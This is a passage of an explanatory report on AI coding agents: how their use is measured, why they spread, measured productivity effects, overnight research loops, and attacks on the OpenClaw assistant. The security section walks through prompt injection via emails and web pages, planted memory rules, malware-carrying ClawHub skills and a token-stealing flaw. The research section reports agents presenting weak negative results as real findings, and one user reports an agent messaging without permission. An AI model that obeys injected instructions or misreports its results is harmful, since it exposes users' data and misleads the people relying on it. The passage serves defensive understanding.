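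Counting only pull requests makes the comparison between Claude Code and Codex fairer, but still uneven. In late October, Amplifying recorded about 1.6 million pull requests a week from Claude Code and 334,000 from Codex, a ratio of nearly five to one. But the Codex figure is an estimate that covers only pull requests from its cloud service, so it leaves out those from people who run Codex on their own computers and submit the results themselves.

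Counting a different trace can put another agent first. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counts pull requests by the account that opened them. Copilot ranked first by this method, with 88,943 pull requests in 30 days, because it works through its own account. Claude Code usually works through its user's account, so the method misses most of what it does. The other evidence supports Claude Code's lead well, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

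### Stars measure attention

OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on GitHub in late August 2026, and its star count had roughly doubled since mid-February. But it is not among the leading agents in any of the studies of project traces.

This is weaker evidence of low use than it seems. The January catalogue could not have included OpenClaw because its data came from October 2025, a month before OpenClaw's first commit. Because OpenClaw is a personal assistant, someone can also use it every day to answer email and book appointments without leaving any trace in a code repository. The trace studies can show that OpenClaw is not a leading coding agent, but they do not measure how many people use it for other things.

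The stars cannot show that either, since people can star a project without installing it. Zarzycki warns that projects can manipulate their star counts and cites research that identified about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub.

Other public counts have similar weaknesses. A fork shows that someone copied the code, but not that they ran it. OpenClaw's maintainers found that some people were copying other contributors' pull requests to raise their own totals of accepted work, which the project displayed as a badge.

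Stars also affect the adoption figures, because researchers use them to choose projects. In the study by Díaz and colleagues, 17.4% of repositories with no stars had at least one of the team documents, compared with 65.3% of those with more than 100. Zarzycki found instruction files in 23.2% of the least-starred projects in the census and 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. A study limited to well-known projects will therefore find these files in a much larger share of projects than one that includes the many repositories with no stars.

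## Why agents spread first in coding and then in research

At the start of 2025 few software projects used a coding agent, but by February 2026 more than a fifth of established GitHub projects showed traces of one. Better models are the best explanation for why agents took off in 2025 and not two years earlier. Programmers took them up before accountants or lawyers did largely because programmers already had easy, automatic ways to check a piece of work and undo it.

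### What changed in 2025

Robbes and colleagues observed rapid growth from March 2025, the month after Anthropic introduced Claude Code. Most of the conditions that favour coding agents existed long before then.

| Possible cause | In place since | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and compilers | Decades earlier | Why programming came first |
| Text-based tools, such as the command line | Decades earlier | Why programming came first |
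| Version control, which can undo changes | Decades earlier | Why programmers could let an agent fail |
| Easy installation | Years earlier | Why a curious programmer could try an agent in minutes |
| Open-source harnesses | 2023 | Why there are so many different agents |
| Models that can manage a long series of tool calls | About early 2025, and improving since | Why growth began when it did |
| Flat-fee subscriptions for agents | During 2025 | Heavier use by people who already had an agent |
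| Shared formats for add-ons | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Why people could easily switch agents |

AutoGPT, an open-source agent, helps separate these causes. Zaninotto dates its first commit to 16 March 2023, and by September 2026 it had 187,000 stars, more than Codex. Programmers therefore had an open harness, tests, version control and the command line two years before coding agents became widely used. They probably still lacked a model that could complete a long job.

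Small improvements in a model make a large difference over many steps. In 50-step jobs where any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of the jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. Real agents recover from some of their mistakes, so the difference is less extreme in practice. But an agent can still go from a curiosity to a useful tool without a sudden large improvement in the model.

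Robbes and colleagues consider the model the biggest contributor to a coding agent's performance, and point to progress in tool use and in reasoning over many steps. Growth sped up in early 2026, just after stronger models came out, which fits their view. Harnesses improved over the same period, but in Liu and Han's tests a year-old version of Claude Code did about as well as the current one. Models have continued to improve since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

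Shared formats mostly arrived too late to have started the growth. The website for AGENTS.md listed 19 compatible agents by mid-November 2025. Superpowers, the most-starred collection of add-ons in Zaninotto's survey, began only in October 2025. These formats make it easier to move between agents, which may be one reason a third of the projects with agents used more than one.

### How tests make up for an unreliable model

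The agent that fixed the bakery's pricing program could run a test after each change, at almost no cost. Programmers have many such checks. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects code with certain errors, and large projects often have thousands of tests.

Automatic checks let people make good use of a model that is often wrong. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

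1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a working program, ten attempts produce at least one 89% of the time, and running the test shows which ones work. Without the test, the bakery owner would have ten programs, about two of them working, and would have to examine them all to find out which.

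An agent often does better than the formula predicts because it doesn't start afresh each time. When a test fails with "expected 5.40, got 6.00", the model can use that message in its next attempt.

The formula assumes that the check never accepts a wrong answer. The bakery's test tries only one order, so a program that charged £5.40 for everything would pass it. Imagine a check that accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, with an agent that stops at the first answer the check accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then:

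*p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 20%, 71% of the accepted answers are right, and giving the agent more attempts does not raise that share. On a harder task, where *p* is 2%, only 17% are right. A test that is good enough for routine work can therefore be nearly useless for difficult work. Tests also miss things that matter to people. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that maintainers would refuse many repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

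Repeated attempts also help less when they tend to fail on the same tasks. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on average may have a 20% chance on every task, or it may always solve one task in five and never solve the others, in which case ten attempts succeed no more often than one. A model with a 40% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest also averages 20%, but ten attempts solve about 50% of the tasks, compared with 89% in the table.

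Letting an agent retry a task repeatedly is practical only if its failures do little harm. Version control keeps earlier states of a project, so a programmer can discard a bad change with one command. But an agent that emails the wrong price to a bakery's customers can't take the message back and try again.

Programmers' tools also suited language models. Code is text, and the command line takes and returns text, so Mini-SWE-Agent needs no other tool. An agent would need an extra connection to work in an accounting program designed to be used with a mouse.

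Programmers seem to choose tasks with these advantages in mind. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check and in which mistakes would do little harm. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. The survey supports the idea that checks matter, though comparing well-tested projects with poorly tested ones would test it more directly.

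### Price, convenience and colleagues

Price and ease of installation can't explain why some people adopt an agent and others with the same access don't. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers Microsoft engineers who could all use GitHub's Copilot CLI from January 2026. It excludes engineers with access to Claude Code, who had a different choice to make.

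Use by colleagues was the best predictor of which engineers tried Copilot CLI. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if nobody had. For an engineer with a 5% chance of starting in a given week, that would mean a chance of about 14%. Having a manager who used it raised the odds by 82%.

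These figures suggest that agents spread within a company much as other tools do, once a few people have found them useful. The figures don't prove that engineers copied one another, because similar people tend to work together and some managers may have told their staff to use the tool.

Engineers who had often used Copilot in their code editor also had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new tool. They were then slightly less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they could easily go back to Copilot. The engineers who had been merging the most code before January were the most likely to continue.

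Cheap subscriptions probably led individual programmers to use agents more, since a heavy user could pay far less than if they paid per token. But subscriptions weren't necessary for growth. Claude Code attracted its first users when they had to pay for every token, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens.

### How much an open licence can explain

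Closed tools have led most counts of agent use, and Claude and Copilot alone made up over half of the uptake that Robbes and colleagues detected in February 2026. Even if everyone who used an open harness would otherwise have had no agent, open licences would directly account for less than half of the detected uptake.

The real share is probably much smaller, because most of those people could have used a closed agent. It could be somewhat larger than the traces show if many users of open harnesses leave no signature. Both agents in Microsoft's rollout were closed, which is further evidence that an open licence is not essential.

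Open harnesses may also have helped closed ones spread, by giving developers of closed harnesses ideas to copy and competitors to keep up with. Nobody has measured this effect. But it could hardly have started the growth, because open harnesses had been available since 2023.

An open licence matters more to people who need to alter a harness or use it with several providers' models. Researchers often need to do both, so open licensing may explain more of the spread of agents in research than in ordinary programming.

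### Measured effects on programmers' work

Rapid uptake doesn't prove that agents save time. METR's early 2025 trial became well known because it found that developers took longer with AI. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

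Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. This is still good evidence that people misjudge their own gains, but it reveals little about current agents, because the models are long out of date and the developers mostly worked alongside the AI rather than handing it whole tasks.

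METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because agents had become so popular. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept this condition. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped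 most, so the true gain is probably larger than the estimates.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. At the median, they estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and 3 times as fast. Value can rise less than speed because people also use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Respondents estimated that AI was already raising the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, but METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same period. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could examine public work by two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

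Records of what people produced avoid this problem. In the second half of their study, Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked at Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who never used the tools to predict how much these engineers would have produced without them. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

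This gain came on top of the AI tools already in the engineers' editors, and it had not clearly faded by the end of April. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, they found no effect, as they should have. But people who start in the first week are keener than most, and the prediction can't fully correct for that. A merged pull request may also be small or of little value. The researchers also found that Copilot CLI users gained about twice as much as Claude Code users, but they work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so this finding calls for caution.

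Another study from Microsoft, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks. Engineers may write more code and use Copilot more in busy weeks, so the study compared weeks in which the same engineer spent equal time coding. Engineers completed more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot more, though the increase levelled off at high use. The study did not assign Copilot use at random, so easier tasks could still explain part of the difference.

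Hua used a loss of access to Claude Fable 5 to test whether developers get more done with a stronger model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export control directive cut off all customers for 19 days. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% to Fable 5's 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout.

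Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened about five pull requests a day with and without it. After access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5, compared with 82% before the suspension. Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next and found no increase in merging.

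The share of pull requests merged within a week had little room to rise, because it was already about 93% for these developers. It is also a weak test of quality, because a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of the merges were by the pull request's own author, typically within half an hour.

This result is compatible with the view that better models started the growth. A model has to be good enough at a task before people will hand it over, but a stronger model adds little on tasks that a weaker one can already do. Hua suggests that most of the work people gave to agents was within the older model's ability.

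The studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the tools can help but that the evidence doesn't support one simple answer for all settings. Regular use of agents now seems likely to moderately increase the number of changes programmers finish, but how much those changes are worth is much less clear.

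### Research loops that run overnight

Much research on AI consists of changing a program, running it and looking at a score, so coding agents could move into this work without many new tools. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which sets up such a loop, under the MIT licence. It contains no harness, so the user opens the folder in Claude Code, Codex or another agent and asks the agent to begin.

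The folder has three main files. One prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent must not change it. A second contains the code that trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything there. The third contains the instructions, which a person writes. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Change the training code.
2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure how well the model predicts text that it has not seen.
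4. Keep the change if the score has improved, and otherwise discard it.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, and lower is better. The fixed time limit makes experiments on the same machine comparable and allows about 12 of them an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy suggests turning off all the agent's permission prompts, since nobody will be awake to answer them.

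Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, during which it conducted 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Those 20 changes made training a larger model 11% faster. The project's own records support this. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how quickly people can train a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, changes found by a private version of autoresearch cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

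About 3% of the attempts succeeded. That rate is good enough when a reliable score can identify the successes, though it would be poor for a human researcher. By the earlier formula, a night of 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 94% chance of finding at least one improvement.

Some scores vary between identical runs. Before the agent's changes, Karpathy ran one training command seven times and got results from 0.251 to 0.268 on the leaderboard's main test. Three fell below GPT-2's score of 0.257. An agent that kept every change with a higher score on this test would sometimes keep a change because of a lucky run. The loop instead uses the prediction score, which varies less, and Karpathy repeated the final run five times.

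People still made several important choices. Karpathy wrote the original program, selected the score and tried the changes on the larger model. People also set the previous record by switching to a different training dataset, which cut the time from about 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%. The agent in the public version of autoresearch couldn't have found that improvement, because it isn't allowed to change the data file.

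The method also works on ordinary software. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, applied a variant of it to Liquid, a program he began in 2005 for producing web pages. Lütke wrote the instructions and a script that ran the existing tests and timed the program. In about 120 experiments over two days, the agent made Liquid 53% faster at its main job. The tests guarded against changes that would have sped up Liquid by breaking it.

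The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some idea of what agents add to human work. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged that none of the four contained a deep new idea, but neither did many recent records set by people alone. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which nobody had noticed.

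### Research without a ready score

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In mathematics, proof-checking software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however unusual the idea behind it. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system, had a model write programs and kept the ones that scored best, which led to improvements on mathematical and computing problems. Other research has no such check, because part of the work is deciding what counts as a good answer.

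An agent can struggle to improve even a clear score if progress requires a new method rather than many small changes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so it can't show how often agents would match human researchers in general.

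In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also removed the fixed score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, which they chose because it works with any provider's models.

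The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the researchers later found. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers rather than designing better experiments. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

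Better reviews alone would therefore not have saved these papers. In terms of the earlier formula, each attempt had a very low chance of success, and the attempts were too similar for repetition to help. A human researcher might have abandoned the approach and started again.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the same failures appeared, so OpenClaw probably did not cause them. The authors knew they were reviewing an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach, but the papers also broke basic conference rules on length. Two projects are a small sample, and Anthropic has since released two stronger versions of Opus.

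## Attacks through messages, add-ons and exposed installations

An outsider can use a person's agent against them by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, by publishing a harmful add-on, or by connecting to an installation that its owner left open to the internet. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, which reads its user's messages, runs commands on the user's computer and accepts add-ons from strangers. Security researchers have studied it closely since it suddenly became popular in January 2026.

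OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, didn't present it as a finished product. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, quotes his warning that "most non-techies should not install this."

### Instructions hidden in an email or web page

Suppose the bakery owner connects OpenClaw to her email and asks it to answer customers. A stranger then attempts a prompt injection attack by sending an email that looks like a cake order but also tells the agent to reply with her recent invoices. The harness adds the email to the history, as it does with any tool result, so the model receives her request and the stranger's instruction as parts of one long text. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it uses ordinary tool calls to find and send the invoices.

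A stranger can attack an agent through a message without a password or a fault in the harness's code. Most software keeps commands separate from data, so an online shop doesn't carry out a sentence that a customer types into the address field. A language model receives both as text and can mistake data for commands. Developers can label outside material and train models to ignore instructions in it, but these measures reduce the risk without eliminating it. Permission rules may not stop the attack either. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that the harness receives a legitimate tool call and cannot tell who prompted it.

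Almost anything an agent reads can carry such text. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool output. Some of OpenClaw's published flaws involved less obvious places, including Slack channel descriptions, the headers of an error log and folder names. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw's developers had treated these as information and hadn't considered that someone might write an instruction there.

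Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the attack on OpenClaw in *Taming OpenClaw*. In one test, text planted in a web page made the agent output a phrase of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its task. In another, they planted a false rule in the agent's long-term memory, and the agent refused harmless requests in later sessions. An agent with a memory can therefore keep misbehaving after its user deletes the original message.

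These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often. In one informal experiment, a researcher posted requests on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to see whether any agents would reveal information or run a command. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* (2026) reports "minimal success", though some accounts did give information. The result is hard to interpret because nobody could tell which accounts were agents and which were people pretending to be agents.

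Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, because trying again takes almost no effort or money. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 emails to the bakery will work. If the attacker instead sends one email to each of 10,000 users, about 100 will work.

Nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it makes sense to limit what a successful injection can do. In June 2025 Willison described what he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the content it reads and have it send private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

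The bakery owner has all three, and she could give up any of them:

- **Private data:** She could give the agent a separate mailbox that receives only orders, so it has no invoices to find.
- **Untrusted content:** She could stop it reading messages from strangers, but then it couldn't answer customers.
- **Outside communication:** She could have it write drafts for her to send, and cut off its access to the web, since even a request for a web page can carry data out.

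The separate mailbox or the drafts would inconvenience her little. But many people install OpenClaw because it combines all three, so following this advice means giving up part of what they wanted. The advice also deals only with theft, since an agent with no way to communicate can still delete files or save a false rule in its memory.

### Harmful skills in the public registry

An attacker can also get a user to install a malicious add-on. OpenClaw's users share add-ons, called skills, through ClawHub, a public registry. The harness puts a skill's instructions into the model's context window at the start of a session. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw gave these instructions the same trust as the user's own and did not check whether a skill had been altered. A user who installs a malicious skill is therefore adding a prompt injection to the model's context.

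*ClawHavoc* (2026), from the security company Koi, reports the first full audit of ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent working with Koi researcher Oren Yomtov examined all 2,857 skills then available, and Yomtov checked every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills, or 12%, of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, or roughly 8%.

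Most of the 335 skills worked the same way. A skill offered something attractive, such as a summary of a YouTube video, but its documentation told the user to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. More than 100 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, and 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

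Suwansathit and colleagues describe a fake Yahoo Finance skill that had no financial functions. It caused the agent to give the user instructions for installing a program, which the user might then run because they had reason to trust the agent. This method avoids the harness's controls altogether, since a sandbox around the agent does not protect against something the user installs outside it.

Six of the skills Koi found used other methods. Two did search a betting market, but a line hidden among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the computer. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent away the file where OpenClaw kept its keys to other services.

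ClawHub responded by adding automatic screening. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two delivered password-stealing programs by much the same trick as in February, and a third did so from a file that exceeded the scanners' size limits.

The other two skills targeted users' money without stealing passwords. One presented itself as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its author's website and told the agent to always recommend them through links that earned the author a commission. The author could change the list at any time, so even a user who read the skill carefully before installing it could not know what it would recommend later. The other had agents pool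 their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, and the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any. Outside buyers could then mistake the agents' activity for real demand.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. A user who has already installed a malicious skill may need to do more than delete it, because some of the early ones also set up a scheduled job that kept running after the skill was deleted. The user also needs to remove the malware and replace any passwords and keys it could have read.

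Estimates of how many skills are dangerous depend on what researchers count. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender found about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks to be malicious, compared with Koi's 12%. Wang and colleagues cite a much larger survey by Cisco, which found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 agent skills. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, and programmers mostly introduce them by accident, so the 26% is weak evidence of how many authors intended harm.

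Koi's researchers had already seen the same pattern in browser extensions and in npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python. A malicious skill can do more damage than most browser extensions because the agent may have access to email, files and the command line. OpenClaw's developers still treat the decision to install as the user's responsibility. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a July advisory, notes that installed plugins "remain trusted" under OpenClaw's security model.

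### Installations open to the internet

An attacker who can reach an agent's controls can give it orders without tricking anyone. An OpenClaw owner uses a web page to manage the gateway, the program that connects the chat apps, the model and the user's computer. Anyone who gets into that page can read the owner's messages and files, copy the owner's keys for other services and write to the owner's friends in the owner's name.

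People usually expose this page because they want to reach their assistant from anywhere. According to Cruz, the setup program asks whether the gateway should accept connections only from the same computer, from any network, or through a private network such as Tailscale. Someone who rents a server and chooses any network then gets an error, because OpenClaw blocks insecure connections from other computers. Cruz found two common ways around this. Some users turned off the check on which device was connecting. Others put a second program in front of the gateway, which made every visitor appear to be on the gateway's own computer and could remove the need for a password. Otherwise, OpenClaw required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a" as one.

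Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's gateway accepted outside connections by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, says the gateway accepts only local connections unless the user changes the setting. *Beyond the Hype*, by the security company SecurityScorecard, reports that it accepted connections from any network. Cruz's account of the setup program suggests that the initial setting depended at least partly on what the user chose.

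Counts of exposed installations in early 2026 range from about 21,000 to 135,000, apart from one of 312,000. The 135,000 figure comes from Constantinescu (2026), *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, an article about SecurityScorecard's research. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* gives the 312,000 figure and dates the search to February 2025, which must be a misprint for 2026 because OpenClaw did not yet exist.

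| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages titled with one of the project's two earlier names |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different installations seen in daily scans of the default port |
| SecurityScorecard, first search | February | 24,034 | Control pages, by title |
| SecurityScorecard, second search | Within a day of the first | 40,214 | Installations showing the project's icon |
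| Constantinescu | 12 February | Over 135,000 | Internet-facing installations, by an unclear method |
| Flare | 18 February | Over 312,000 | Computers with the default port open |

Some of the difference is real growth. Cruz's team saw the number of installations online rise by 177% between 27 and 28 January. The team's total is also cumulative, so it includes installations owners had already shut down.

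But the counting method matters more. SecurityScorecard says its count rose from 24,034 to 40,214 within a day, but only 23,505 of the 40,214 had a working control page, slightly fewer than in the first search, so the increase came mainly from searching for icons instead of titles. One computer can also appear more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses.

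Constantinescu describes the 135,000 figure as a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day. Tens of thousands of people are unlikely to have installed OpenClaw within hours, so this jump too probably reflects a change in what the team counted. Flare's figure is the weakest, because an open port doesn't show which program is using it. The two title searches agree fairly well, so 20,000 to 25,000 is the best-supported estimate of working control pages in those first weeks.

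Censys found that most exposed pages still required a token for access. SecurityScorecard classed 35.4% of the installations as vulnerable to takeover. Its figures for installations linked to earlier breaches are harder to trust. The company's page gives 53,300, more than the 42,900 addresses it found in total, while Infosecurity Magazine reported 549.

Exposure may have fallen after February. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a blog post, gives a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March and calls this a sharp fall from the February peak. The March count is still almost three times Censys's January figure, though the January search covered only the two older names.

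An owner who knows the gateway is exposed can fix the problem easily. They can set the gateway to accept only local connections, use a private network to reach it from elsewhere, and replace any keys that were on the exposed machine.

### A takeover that needed one click

Until 29 January 2026, even a gateway that accepted only local connections was unsafe. In OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the maintainers describe the flaw, CVE-2026-25253, which they rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

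OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it at once, and sent it the user's stored access token, which works like a password. An attacker only had to get the user to click a link or visit a web page that pointed the control page to the attacker's server. With the token, the attacker could use the victim's browser as a bridge to the gateway on the victim's computer and send it commands that looked like valid ones from its owner.

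The attacker could then switch off the approval prompts and the sandbox before running commands on the computer. These protections exist mainly to contain a model that makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. They could not stop someone with the owner's token, because the owner is allowed to change them. The model played no part in this attack, so a better-trained model would not have prevented it.

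depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the security company found the flaw. Its automated system read OpenClaw's public code and traced how the address moved through three files. Each step looked harmless alone, but together they leaked the token. One of the company's researchers then found a second weakness, which made the attack work on gateways closed to the internet. Someone else had reported the same flaw independently, and the vulnerability record in GCVE (2026) also cites work by another security company, Ethiack.

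OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 by making the control page ask the user to confirm any new gateway address. They released it before depthfirst published its account on 1 February, but each user had to install it. SecurityScorecard found that most of the exposed installations it identified were running older versions. Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, explains in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that the number of vulnerable systems usually falls after a first scan as people update, but that the number for OpenClaw rose because so many new users were arriving.

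### What the flaws have in common

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An advisory is a formal notice of a flaw, usually with its fix. The gateway accounted for 121 and the connections to messaging apps for 119, together just over half. Another 77 concerned the rules on which commands the agent may run. Only 28 concerned skills and plugins, and only 11 concerned the text that reaches the model.

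Many of the messaging flaws arose because, on several services, OpenClaw identified senders by their display name, which anyone can change, instead of the permanent number that the service gives each account. If the bakery owner told OpenClaw to obey messages only from her sister Anna, a stranger could change their name to Anna and give the agent orders. Thirteen advisories record this mistake on different services, because programmers had written each connection separately. In at least two cases, a test confirmed that matching by name worked, but nobody had asked whether it was safe. The fix was to delete the code that accepted names.

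The command rules had a similar problem. OpenClaw tried to recognise a forbidden command from its text, but there are many ways to write the same command. Each time someone found one that the rules missed, the developers had to fix another flaw.

Prompt injection may be a larger risk than the 11 advisories suggest, because an advisory records a specific fault that a programmer can repair, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email isn't that kind of fault. The advisories identify faults in OpenClaw's code and don't show how attackers got in.

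Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, drew more directly on users' experience. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. Two open-weight models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also reviewed 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub project and kept 180. They matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 examples of 59 types.

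Failures to control access made up 35% of the examples. One user wrote that OpenClaw had begun sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Exposed private information accounted for 18% and injection for 17%. The injection share is much higher than 11 in 470, partly because the category also includes ordinary failures to check input. Some reports involved no attacker. In one, an agent used about two million tokens overnight by retrying the same task.

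The researchers then extracted 543 pieces of advice from the comments on the Reddit posts and grouped them into seven strategies. The last column applies each strategy to the bakery.

| Strategy | Share of advice | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | 27% | Give the agent a mailbox that receives only orders |
| Isolate the agent | 17% | Run it on a spare computer or in a sandbox |
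| Monitor it | 14% | Keep a log of its actions and read it |
| Check skills and plugins | 12% | Write her own skills, or read others before installing them |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | Keep her bank login off that computer |
| Require approval | 10% | Confirm each email before it goes out |
| Restrict the network | 10% | Keep the control page off the public internet |

These percentages show how often people recommended each measure, not how well it works. The reports are not confirmed attacks, and people who had no trouble had little reason to post. Akhond and colleagues see the advice as a sign that users are making up for protections that OpenClaw should have had from the start. That seems right for most of the recommendations, but the owner still chooses which mailbox to connect, whatever the default settings are.

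### How much of this comes from open code

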